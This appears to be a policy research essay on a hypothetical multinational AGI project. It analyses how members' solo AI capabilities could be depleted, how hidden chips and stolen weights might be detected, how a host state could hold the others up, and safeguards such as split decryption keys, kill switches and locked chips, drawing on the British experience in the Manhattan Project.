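When the member recovers, it will have the capability that the project had when the member left, but the project will probably have advanced since then. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 points apart. At that pace, the project would gain 1.4 points during a 2.6-year recovery, so the member would still trail by more than the difference between those two models. The project would probably also have far more compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for 2.6 years, it would grow about 21-fold.

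A government that left the joint project would have little reason to expect a military lead, but it may not mind being behind if it wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices.

These rates of progress come from companies racing each other. A joint project without rivals might move more slowly, and MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its next model safe. A member that recovered during a long pause could reach the frontier or pass it. The project's caution would then make leaving more attractive, at least to a government that did not share it.

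### Rebuilding the data centers

A departing member may not have to wait for better methods if it can buy enough chips and build data centers to house them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) cites Epoch AI's findings that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months and that the fastest frontier facility so far took about 4. These times come from companies that had already arranged suppliers and power, so most governments would probably need longer. Even so, at most of the rates above, a rich member with access to chips could replace its data centers sooner than it could make up a hundredfold shortage of compute through better methods.

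Depletion therefore depends heavily on whether a departing member can still buy chips. China has its own AI chip industry, but its companies are still far behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Finke uses the construction times to recommend four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits AI. He is mainly worried about a state outside the agreement that starts building, because the members would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. In a project that relied on depletion, though, a longer notice period would give a departing member more time to prepare a solo program before its partners cut it off, if it could build data centers and order chips during that period. The 12 months' notice that Scher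 and colleagues propose avoids this problem only because the departing state has to give up or disable its large clusters during that time.

### Open-weight models as a floor

Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Brookings notes that governments can obtain Chinese models near the frontier at very low marginal cost, and recommends open-weight models as a fallback for middle powers that lose access to closed ones.

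These models set a floor under every member's exit value. In the three-state example, depletion lowered C's exit value to 5. If an open-weight model is worth 12 to any government that can run it, C's exit value cannot fall below 12, whatever the project does with C's laboratories and large clusters. C would still stay, because its share of 20 is higher. But if the project's own model were only four months ahead of the free one, the project would probably be worth less than 100, and C's share might fall below 20.

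The floor could fall behind the frontier even without a treaty. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading states to press developers not to release models that others could turn into weapons.

A complete ban on frontier training outside the project would stop new open-weight frontier models, as long as the project kept its own weights secret and the main developers' governments complied. It wouldn't remove existing open models, because people all over the world have copies. The best open model would stay roughly as capable as it was when the ban began, while the project moved ahead. After two years, a departing member might have a model more than two years out of date, instead of four months. If China stayed outside the agreement and its companies kept publishing their models, the open models available to everyone would keep improving.

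A compute cap would work less well than a complete ban because developers could keep improving the models they train below it, a point Finke makes about caps in general. According to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times MAGIC's limit of 10^24. At the sixfold rate, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit about nine months later. Open-weight developers could probably keep improving their models for years without reaching MacAskill's proposed threshold of 10^27 FLOP. To keep the floor from rising, members would have to lower the cap repeatedly, restrict research into better methods, or forbid developers to publish the weights of their best models.

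## Can states prove that they have held nothing back?

Depletion lowers a member's exit value only if the member gives up what it promised to. A government that kept a secret data center would have a better outside option than its partners thought, and it might leave when they expected it to stay. The partners would therefore want proof that the chips a member has declared are in the pool, idle or doing permitted work. They would also want proof that it has no undeclared chips and has not kept model weights, code or a research team for a program of its own.

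*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, because a joint institution usually gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. It rates rules about what data centers may compute as unverifiable today, but probably verifiable after a few years of intense work. A project that holds members by removing their solo options needs both kinds of agreement, because the chips a member contributes reveal nothing about any it kept.

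| Method | What it could show | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | In use, but incomplete |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centers are | In use |
| On-site inspectors | Whether declared chips are present and running | Familiar from arms control, proposed for AI |
| Recording network traffic and repeating computations | What declared chips compute | Pilot system under construction |
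| Limits on data transfer between chips | That declared chips are not training large models | Experiments and prototypes |
| Activity logs inside chips | What declared chips compute | Proposed, though some chips have related security features |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything that enough people know about | Available, but of uncertain reliability |

### Declared chips

Much of the work on checking declared chips builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the snapshots, so that an owner could not pass off a forbidden run as a permitted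 one. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward, to stop anyone from building a stock that inspectors never see. Shavit presented this as a design with several unsolved problems.

Random samples can be small because frontier training uses thousands of chips at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the arithmetic for a related check on newly made security devices. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of the devices and a cheat has altered *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testing one device in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching a cheat who had altered 1,000 devices, and a 99 percent chance if the cheat had altered 5,000.

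*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices that would record either network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that cheating states could get around the chip features and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

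Harack and colleagues estimate that new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not rule out a back door. Separate devices can use older, simpler technology, and engineers might build and install them after as little as several months of focused work.

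Several groups are working on such devices, including the network tap, which records data passing between chips or in and out of a data center. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the verifier would receive only a signed digital fingerprint of each record, while the owner would keep the data. The verifier could later choose some fingerprints at random. The owner would then have to enter the matching data into a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot version on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price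 of the data center. Traffic inside the building is harder to record because there is so much more of it.

A cruder method is to limit how much data chips can exchange. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated the two uses.

Partners who trust none of these methods can ask the owner to switch the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the fallback. If all declared chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to each building from a single point, and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. Owners can therefore prove the first claim with existing means, but at a high price, because they would lose the revenue the chips could have earned from customers.

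### Undeclared chips

To find undeclared chips, the partners could start by counting all the chips that exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. A single member's hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, since the missing chips have many owners.

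New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, the partners would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the project began.

Recent experience with export controls shows how many chips can go missing without such tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted by the end of 2025, most of them to China. It estimates that about 660,000 were actually smuggled to China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with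 tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total an unanswered question, so other governments would have no agreed figure to check a Chinese declaration against.

A treaty could do better than export controls if its members cooperated. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States require foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. A joint project could ask its members for similar proof of location. But the party hiding chips might then be a member government itself, rather than smugglers evading one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

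Governments can also look for the data centers themselves. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that data centers with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, but that below that size they quickly become harder to detect because small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. This limit rests on one study using public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

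Those results are for data centers that nobody was trying to hide. If a government did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think other governments could not rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would draw about 130 megawatts. Several small sites might also do the work of a large one. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to find the small sites too.

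The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how much AI compute a government could hide in total. Its "Plan A" describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 percent range assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. Of today's 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The project says its team had differing intuitions about covert programs and remains very uncertain.

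A site of that size would need builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, including spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues caution that its success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. People who helped their own government hide a national reserve might well see themselves as patriots, and would probably risk prison if they spoke to foreign inspectors.

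### What a hidden cluster could do

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Large training runs use only part of this capacity, so suppose the hidden chips achieve 40 percent. Ten thousand of them would then deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second.

At this speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 FLOP in about eight years.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Prospects of finding the site |
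|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 790 years | Very poor |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years | Poor |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Good, though not certain if the owner hides it |

Scher and colleagues make more optimistic assumptions about efficiency in their draft treaty, which would shorten all the times by a factor of about 2.5.

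The compute limit determines how small a site inspectors have to find. MAGIC and the 2025 draft agreement set it at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month, and nobody could be confident of finding a site that small. Scher and colleagues therefore want to combine power monitoring and intelligence with mandatory reporting and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Under MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP, most of the chips at a 10,000-chip site would probably wear out before it reached the limit. Inspectors could then concentrate on sites with 100,000 chips or more, which are much harder to hide.

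A high threshold does not stay safe, though, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the compute requirement keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take about 5 × 10^24 in three years. The site with 10,000 chips could then train it in two weeks while staying far below the limit.

### How much can a coalition tolerate?

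How much hidden compute the members can tolerate depends on the purpose of the ban. If they believe that one dangerous training run could be catastrophic, they cannot tolerate any hidden cluster that could complete one, however small its share of the world's chips. If they only want to keep each other in the project, they can tolerate more. A secret run of slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would break MAGIC's rules, but it would make leaving little more attractive, since the member could already download open-weight models trained at that scale.

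For depletion, the size of the hidden cluster relative to the pool matters. Suppose the members want any state that leaves to need at least two years to regain the capability the pool had when the state left. By the formula for recovery time, a state can catch up within two years only if it has at least 1/*g*² of the compute the project used, where *g* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Take a pool of 5 million H100s, about what Google owned at the end of 2025, and assume the project used all of it to train its best model.

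| Yearly fall in compute needed | Largest tolerable hidden share | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11% | 560,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8% | 140,000 |
| 16-fold | 0.4% | 20,000 |

At the threefold rate, the partners could tolerate more hidden chips than the AI Futures Project thinks a government could hide. At the sixfold rate, the limit of 140,000 chips falls in the middle of its estimated range, but that many would be hard to hide in one place. At the sixteenfold rate, the partners would have to rule out hidden clusters of 20,000 chips, which they could not do with confidence. The limits would be lower if the joint project used only part of its pool for its best model. If it used a fifth, for instance, the limit at the sixfold rate would be 28,000.

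The danger from an old reserve should shrink with time if inspectors track all new chips. If the pool grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's total, a hidden share of 2.8 percent would fall to 1.1 percent within a year. At the sixfold rate, the recovery time would rise from two years to about two and a half. The danger is therefore greatest at the start, when members have had time to prepare and inspectors have not finished their inventory.

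Aarne and Petrie similarly accept that some people will have small amounts of unregistered compute, and think a monitoring system could still govern the most powerful models. But partners that cannot measure the hidden amount may assume it is large. A government that suspects the others of keeping a reserve has a reason to keep one too, or to stay out of the project. A member also cannot openly use a secret reserve to ask for a larger share, because it would have to admit to cheating. Its partners might not learn that its share was too small until it left.

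### Weights, code and research teams

Harack and colleagues want verification to focus on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. A file of model weights can sit on ordinary storage drives and uses no power while idle. Shavit warns that once a model is trained, others can copy its weights undetected. An owner can delete a copy in front of inspectors, but this does not prove that there was no other copy.

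The project can keep the weights it produces under joint control, limit how much data can leave the building, and record what does leave. These measures would make copying difficult and might catch an attempt, but they would not prove that no copy exists. They cannot help with models that members trained before they joined, so the partners would have to assume that each member still had its old models and knew how it had built them. Those models would at least become less valuable as the project advanced.

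The calculations above assume that a departing state has to train its own model, and they would not apply if it had a stolen copy of a new one. In about a month, a hundred H100s could carry out 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is the limit for existing models in the 2025 draft agreement. So a state might be able to adapt a copy of the pool's best model with a reserve far too small to rebuild it.

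Research teams are easier to detect than files, because a serious program needs many specialists working together for a long time. Interviews and employment records might show that a group of leading researchers had moved to the same employer without a clear explanation. Baker and colleagues think interviews could expose inconsistencies, perhaps with better lie detectors, but warn that governments could abuse such technology. Harack and colleagues do not consider methods based on people reliable enough to support an agreement on their own. A team could also stay together lawfully, for example by building medical AI, and switch to frontier models as soon as its government left the joint project.

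Methods that researchers remember pose a different problem. Learning them in the pool is not cheating, so inspectors have no violation to find, and researchers cannot give back what they know. The project can limit what each person learns, but it should count what they still learn as part of every member's exit value.

The example of the three states shows roughly how much depletion would remain. Suppose the exit values of 25, 10 and 5 after depletion wrongly leave out what the members learned in the pool, which was worth 20 to A and 15 each to B and C. Adding that knowledge back at full value would raise the exit values to 45, 25 and 20. These figures are probably too high, since the knowledge is worth less to a state without large clusters.

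The shares of 50, 30 and 20 would only just hold. A's margin would fall from 25 to 5, B's from 20 to 5 and C's from 15 to zero. A hidden cluster worth 10 would now tempt all three, though it would have tempted none of them if they had lost the knowledge. A copy of the newest weights could have the same effect without a hidden training cluster. The partners would therefore have to prevent copying from the start, since they could not count on discovering it later.

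## Who gains leverage once members depend on the pool?

A member that hands over all its chips risks hold-up, because its partners can use its dependence to demand better terms. According to *The holdup game* (2020), the economist John Commons used the word in 1924 for bargaining that was nearly immoral but legal, and Victor Goldberg gave it its modern meaning in 1976. In Goldberg's example, a firm can choose among several suppliers until it decides where to build its plant. After that, the supplier it picked faces less competition and can ask for more.

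People who are hard to replace can also hold up their partners. In 1934, William du Pont described a threat by the Fisher brothers to leave General Motors together as "almost a hold up". A member of an AGI project could similarly threaten to withdraw its researchers if the project could not replace them. But the member's position would be much weaker if it had given up its chips and a partner controlled the building that housed them.

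### Hostages and owners

*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) distinguishes generic assets, which their owner can use elsewhere, from specific assets, which are worth much less outside one relationship. Partners come to depend on each other when they invest in specific assets. AI chips are fairly generic, since almost any AI developer could use them. Depletion would deliberately make them specific, for example by fitting the chips with locks so that they work only inside the project.

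*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) observes that credible commitments and credible threats both depend mainly on irreversible, specialized investments. A state that gives up its solo option shows that it intends to stay, but it also gives its partners a way to threaten it.

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) uses the term "hostage" for an asset that someone puts at risk to back a promise. In one example, a franchise chain makes its franchisees rent their land from it on short leases. A franchisee who lowers quality can lose the lease and much of the investment in the site. Williamson argues that franchisees might want this rule because each suffers when another damages the chain's reputation. Members of an AGI project might accept depletion of their solo options for the same reason, though Williamson was writing about companies.

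The holder of a hostage may decide to keep it, especially if it is useful. A good hostage is therefore one that the giver would hate to lose but the holder has little reason to keep. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally has to give one as a hostage, and Williamson advises him to offer the ugly one. Unlocked chips make a poor hostage because a host state with its own engineers could use them immediately. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem*, which models governments that seize private investments, also makes the likelihood of seizure depend partly on whether the government can operate what it takes.

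Fear of hold-up can weaken a project even if nobody leaves. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one wealthy customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later has to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the training cost, so the chef doesn't train. If the customer owns the yacht, the two can replace the skipper, and the chef gets 120. A host state would be in the skipper's position if it could demand a share just because it controlled access to the project. Members that foresaw this might send their second-best researchers or hold back their newest chips.

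### When one member can take everything

In the example of three states, the joint project is worth 100, and depletion has lowered the exit values of A, B and C to 25, 10 and 5. Suppose all the chips are in A's territory. A could seize them and run the project alone, which would be worth 70 to it. B and C would still have only 10 and 5 to fall back on, so A could demand up to 85 and they would gain nothing by refusing.

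A might not get that much. The table also shows what happens if each state gets the value of its best alternative plus a third of what is left.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without a project | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Nobody can seize the pool | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| A's seizure would work half the time | 60 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| A's seizure would certainly work | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| A demands as much as it can | 85 | 10 | 5 |

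If A can certainly seize the pool, B ends up with less than it would have got from the race, and C with no more. Even if A took only the 70 it could get by force, the remaining 30 would just match what B and C would have got from the race. If B and C expect A to use its position, they have no reason to join.

They might still join if they trusted A. Under the original 50/30/20 split, B gets 30 if A keeps its word and 10 if A demands everything. B would expect to do better on average than in the race if it put the chance of such a demand below 50 percent, and C would if it put the chance below two-thirds. Real governments would probably want much better odds, since a loss might threaten their security.

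Depletion therefore requires safeguards against any member seizing the pool, but they don't have to be perfect. Suppose they would defeat a seizure half the time and leave A with 25 when they did. An attempt would then be worth 47.5 to A on average, less than its agreed share of 50. If A used the threat of seizure to bargain for more, B and C would still do better than in the race, as the third row of the table shows.

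### Britain and the Manhattan Project

Britain pooled its scientists in the United States under the two countries' atomic partnership, then lost access to the results. It is the closest historical case of a state losing access in this way, and Bostrom uses it as a warning about agreements between governments.

Britain began in the stronger position. In 1941, the British government's MAUD committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but the British were slow to take up the offer, and the American program then grew much faster than the British one. In July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and recommended a merger while the country still had something to contribute. By early 1943, the Americans had sharply restricted what they shared with Britain.

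In August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored cooperation between Britain and the United States. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would receive after the war. Britain then sent many of its leading atomic scientists to North America to work with the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. About two dozen joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The British had almost no access to the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

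In September 1944, the two leaders agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946. The Act banned sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain.

Britain, the dependent partner, did have some leverage, because the two countries bought uranium jointly and the Americans needed more of it. In January 1948, the British let the United States have a larger share of the ore and gave up their right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return, they received only limited technical information, a small part of the access they had lost.

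But the British scientists had brought home much of what they learned. A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States resumed close cooperation. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the United States more interested in allied science, but Britain's regained ability to build bombs alone probably helped too.

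The case partly supports depletion. After pooling its scientists, Britain could still bring them home and rebuild its solo option, but this took almost six years from the decision to build a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but no official part in it, tested a bomb in 1949, before Britain did. The scientists' know-how probably shortened the British program, but the country also had to build reactors and factories while recovering from the war. In AI, a member that kept its researchers but lost its chips might recover sooner than Britain did, but it would miss more progress in the meantime.

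### Spreading the data centers

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought relies on kill switches, encrypted weights and data centers in several countries to prevent the United States from seizing the project. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. His draft treaty divides compute among countries but leaves out the kill switches and the encryption, so the founders would have to add both.

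Putting half of the compute in the United States would make the deal attractive to Washington, and electricity there is cheaper and the power supply easier to expand, but half is a lot to leave with one host. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a state with half of the project's compute would need less than five months to regain the full project's capability. If the nine founders hosted equal shares, a state that seized its own share would need about 15 months. American officials proposed a similar balance for atomic plants in 1946.

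However, spreading the chips increases the risk of theft, because each site that runs the model by itself needs a usable copy of the weights, which its host might steal. A small host could not do much with a ninth of the chips, but it could pass a stolen model to a larger state. The project could limit this risk by running its newest model at only a few sites, although those hosts would then have more leverage.

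### Who should hold the switches?

MacAskill does not specify how many founders would have to use their kill switches to stop the machines. If any founder could stop them alone, even the smallest could hold up the other eight. If each independently had a 2 percent chance of using its switch in a given year, for good reasons or bad, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 percent. If all nine had to agree, the United States could prevent its partners from stopping a seizure.

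The founders could avoid both problems by requiring four of them to agree before the switch is used. The United States could not block the other eight, and no single government could shut down the project. A group of four might still threaten to use the switch to get money or votes, but it would usually lose something too if the project stopped.

Aarne and Petrie describe a system of mutual switches, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute. They want lagging states to have enough leverage to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the leader's technology, though they don't expect states to use the switches regularly. In a joint project, such a system would give the host as much to fear from a breakdown as its partners have.

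A switch that works by sending a stop signal would be easy to defeat, because a host that had taken over the building could disconnect it. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, as in the signed messages Bostrom suggests, would be safer. The founders would have to decide how long each permission lasts, since monthly permissions would let a host use seized chips for up to a month, while with hourly ones a broken network connection might stop the whole project.

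Hart and Moore argue against giving more than one party a veto over an asset. In their model, each additional veto holder can demand a share of the gains, which discourages others from investing. If a project needs more than half of a key group to succeed, they recommend majority voting rather than unanimity.

Their argument against vetoes applies to investment in people's skills. They note that it may fail if partners build a physical asset together, since whoever owned it outright could keep all the proceeds. An AGI project needs both skills and machines, so the model does not settle whether partners should have vetoes. In the model, a party that is indispensable to an asset should also own it, which would favor American control if the United States were indispensable. But the model covers only the gains from investment, not the danger that the owner might use the asset against its partners.

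### How to split a key

It is easier to encrypt the weights and split the key than to divide a very large file into parts. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this, called threshold secret sharing. Three states could use it as follows if they wanted any two of them to be able to recover the key:

1. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer draws a random line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*.
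2. It gives each state one point on the line. A gets (1, 11), B gets (2, 15) and C gets (3, 19). It then deletes the key and the line.
3. When A and B combine their points, they see that *y* rises by 4 for each step in *x*. They go back one step from A's point and get 11 − 4 = 7.
4. A state with only one point can't recover the key, because a line through that point can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single point gives no information about the key at all.

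For a threshold of six, the computer uses a curve instead of a line:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Here *k* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The curve has six unknowns, so six points determine it, while five are consistent with every possible key. Each of the nine founders gets one point. If up to three of them lost their points or refused to cooperate, the others could still unlock the weights, but any four could prevent it.

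This treats all founders alike. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 do not include the United States, so its partners could unlock the weights without it. The United States might therefore insist on an additional key of its own. That would let it block the others, but it would still need five of them to unlock the weights.

### What the host can do after decryption

A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted, and they are unencrypted whenever the project trains or uses the model. Once six founders combine their points, the chips decrypt the weights and load them into memory. On ordinary machines, a host that controls the building could then copy the weights and never need the founders' permission again.

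The founders could limit the risk by unlocking the weights rarely and for short periods. This might work for a model they kept in storage until they had agreed it was safe, but not for one that ministries and companies used all day, since its weights would be in memory almost constantly. The split key would therefore be least useful once the project began to deliver the benefits most members had joined for.

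Whoever controls the computer that creates the key could also keep a copy. The founders could instead create the key jointly so that no single machine holds all of it. But if ordinary machines have to assemble the key each time someone uses it, the host could steal it then.

### Chips that enforce joint rules

Special hardware could keep the key and the decrypted weights away from the host. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which checks what the AI chip is doing. The founders could release the key only to chips that proved their enclosures were intact. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the secrets on both chips. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out many tiny fuses.

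A chip like this would make a better hostage than an unlocked one, because the member that gave it up would value it but a host that seized it could not use it freely. The design deliberately prevents anyone from triggering the self-destruction remotely. If a host seized the building but didn't open the enclosures, the founders would therefore still need regular permissions to stop the chips.

The chips could also enforce the project's rules on training. In the version Aarne and Petrie describe, the chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them, so a state could not unlock its chips just by announcing its withdrawal. A state that could manufacture chips could leave gradually by making new ones without locks, but its partners would have time to react. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

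The enclosure has to respond to an attack as well as record it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares several types of enclosure. One only shows that somebody has opened it, which would be of little use against a host that had openly seized the site. Another derives the key from the enclosure's physical properties, so damage to the enclosure would also corrupt the key. This type might not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism.

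Secure enclosures have protected smaller chips for decades, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that nobody has extensively tested such protections on the powerful chips used for AI training. These chips produce much more heat, and an enclosure has to let it out without giving an attacker a way in.

The locks would probably protect the pool's computing power better than its model. A host that wanted to use 100,000 chips for its own training would have to defeat the locks on most of them, but according to Aarne and Petrie, it might have to defeat only one to take the model. A host with so many chips could also sacrifice hundreds of them while it looked for a method that worked.

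States would also have to trust the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, so each would want to make them hard to break. They also worry that one state might secretly find a weakness in all the enclosures. If the rules required that state's signature, it could block any repair and become the only state free to ignore them. They think even this possibility could make important states refuse such an agreement.

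In their simple model of two competing blocs, the incentive to defect depends heavily on the advantage of breaking away first. They assume that winning the AI race is worth one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that a bloc that defects first wins 75 percent of the time. They find that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. If we count both defeat and catastrophe as worth zero, the threshold above which both blocs stay is about 11 percent. A host that had seized the whole pool might expect to win 95 percent of the time, which would raise the threshold to about 30 percent. Governments that put the risk at 15 percent would therefore keep an ordinary agreement but might break one that let them seize a pool.

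### What a leaver gets back

Exit terms can limit hold-up even when the safeguards are imperfect. If members agree in advance what a leaver receives, its partners cannot push it much below that amount. The terms also affect entry, because a state gives up less by joining if it knows it can recover something later.

In the three-state example, depletion goes further than it has to. The project could promise A, B and C refunds of 15, 10 and 5 if they left. This would raise their exit values to 40, 20 and 10, the same as they would have got from the race. All three would still stay for their agreed shares of 50, 30 and 20. A could no longer demand 85, because B would leave if it received less than 20, and C would leave if it received less than 10.

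B and C would have to be able to collect their refunds even after A seized the pool. The project could keep the money or some spare chips in a country that A did not control. Chips would be better for a state that needed AI for its defense, since it might not be able to buy them quickly. But they would also help a state that left to race, so the project could return them in stages and stop if the state began frontier training.

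A member that left could also keep some access to finished models. The project would still have to replace the key, because a departed founder's point would still work on any old encrypted copy. The remaining founders would re-encrypt the weights with a new key, distribute new points and delete the old copies. If they missed a copy, the departed founder would still need five others to open it.

A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal may leave members worse off than one with harsh withdrawal terms. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which states generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless all parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, so a founder that wanted to leave might have to negotiate its exit after giving up its chips.

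### How much notice?

Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a data center. He would allow withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 earlier agreements in a study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months, and a state remains bound while it is involved in an armed conflict.

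Finke wrote about a limit on training, under which members keep their own laboratories. A joint project has the further problem that a member may still be learning from the pool after it gives notice. At the sixfold rate, 12 more months of access to the latest methods would cut the compute it needs for the same model to a sixth, while four months would cut it to a little over half. A longer notice period therefore gives the other members more reason to shut the leaver out of their research as soon as it announces its departure.

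A government that expected to be shut out as soon as it gave notice would prepare in secret and announce its withdrawal as late as possible. The project could instead close its newest research to the departing government but let it keep using finished models until the notice period ended. This would also give the government time to reconsider. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed its decision before the notice period ended, although it announced its withdrawal again in 2003.

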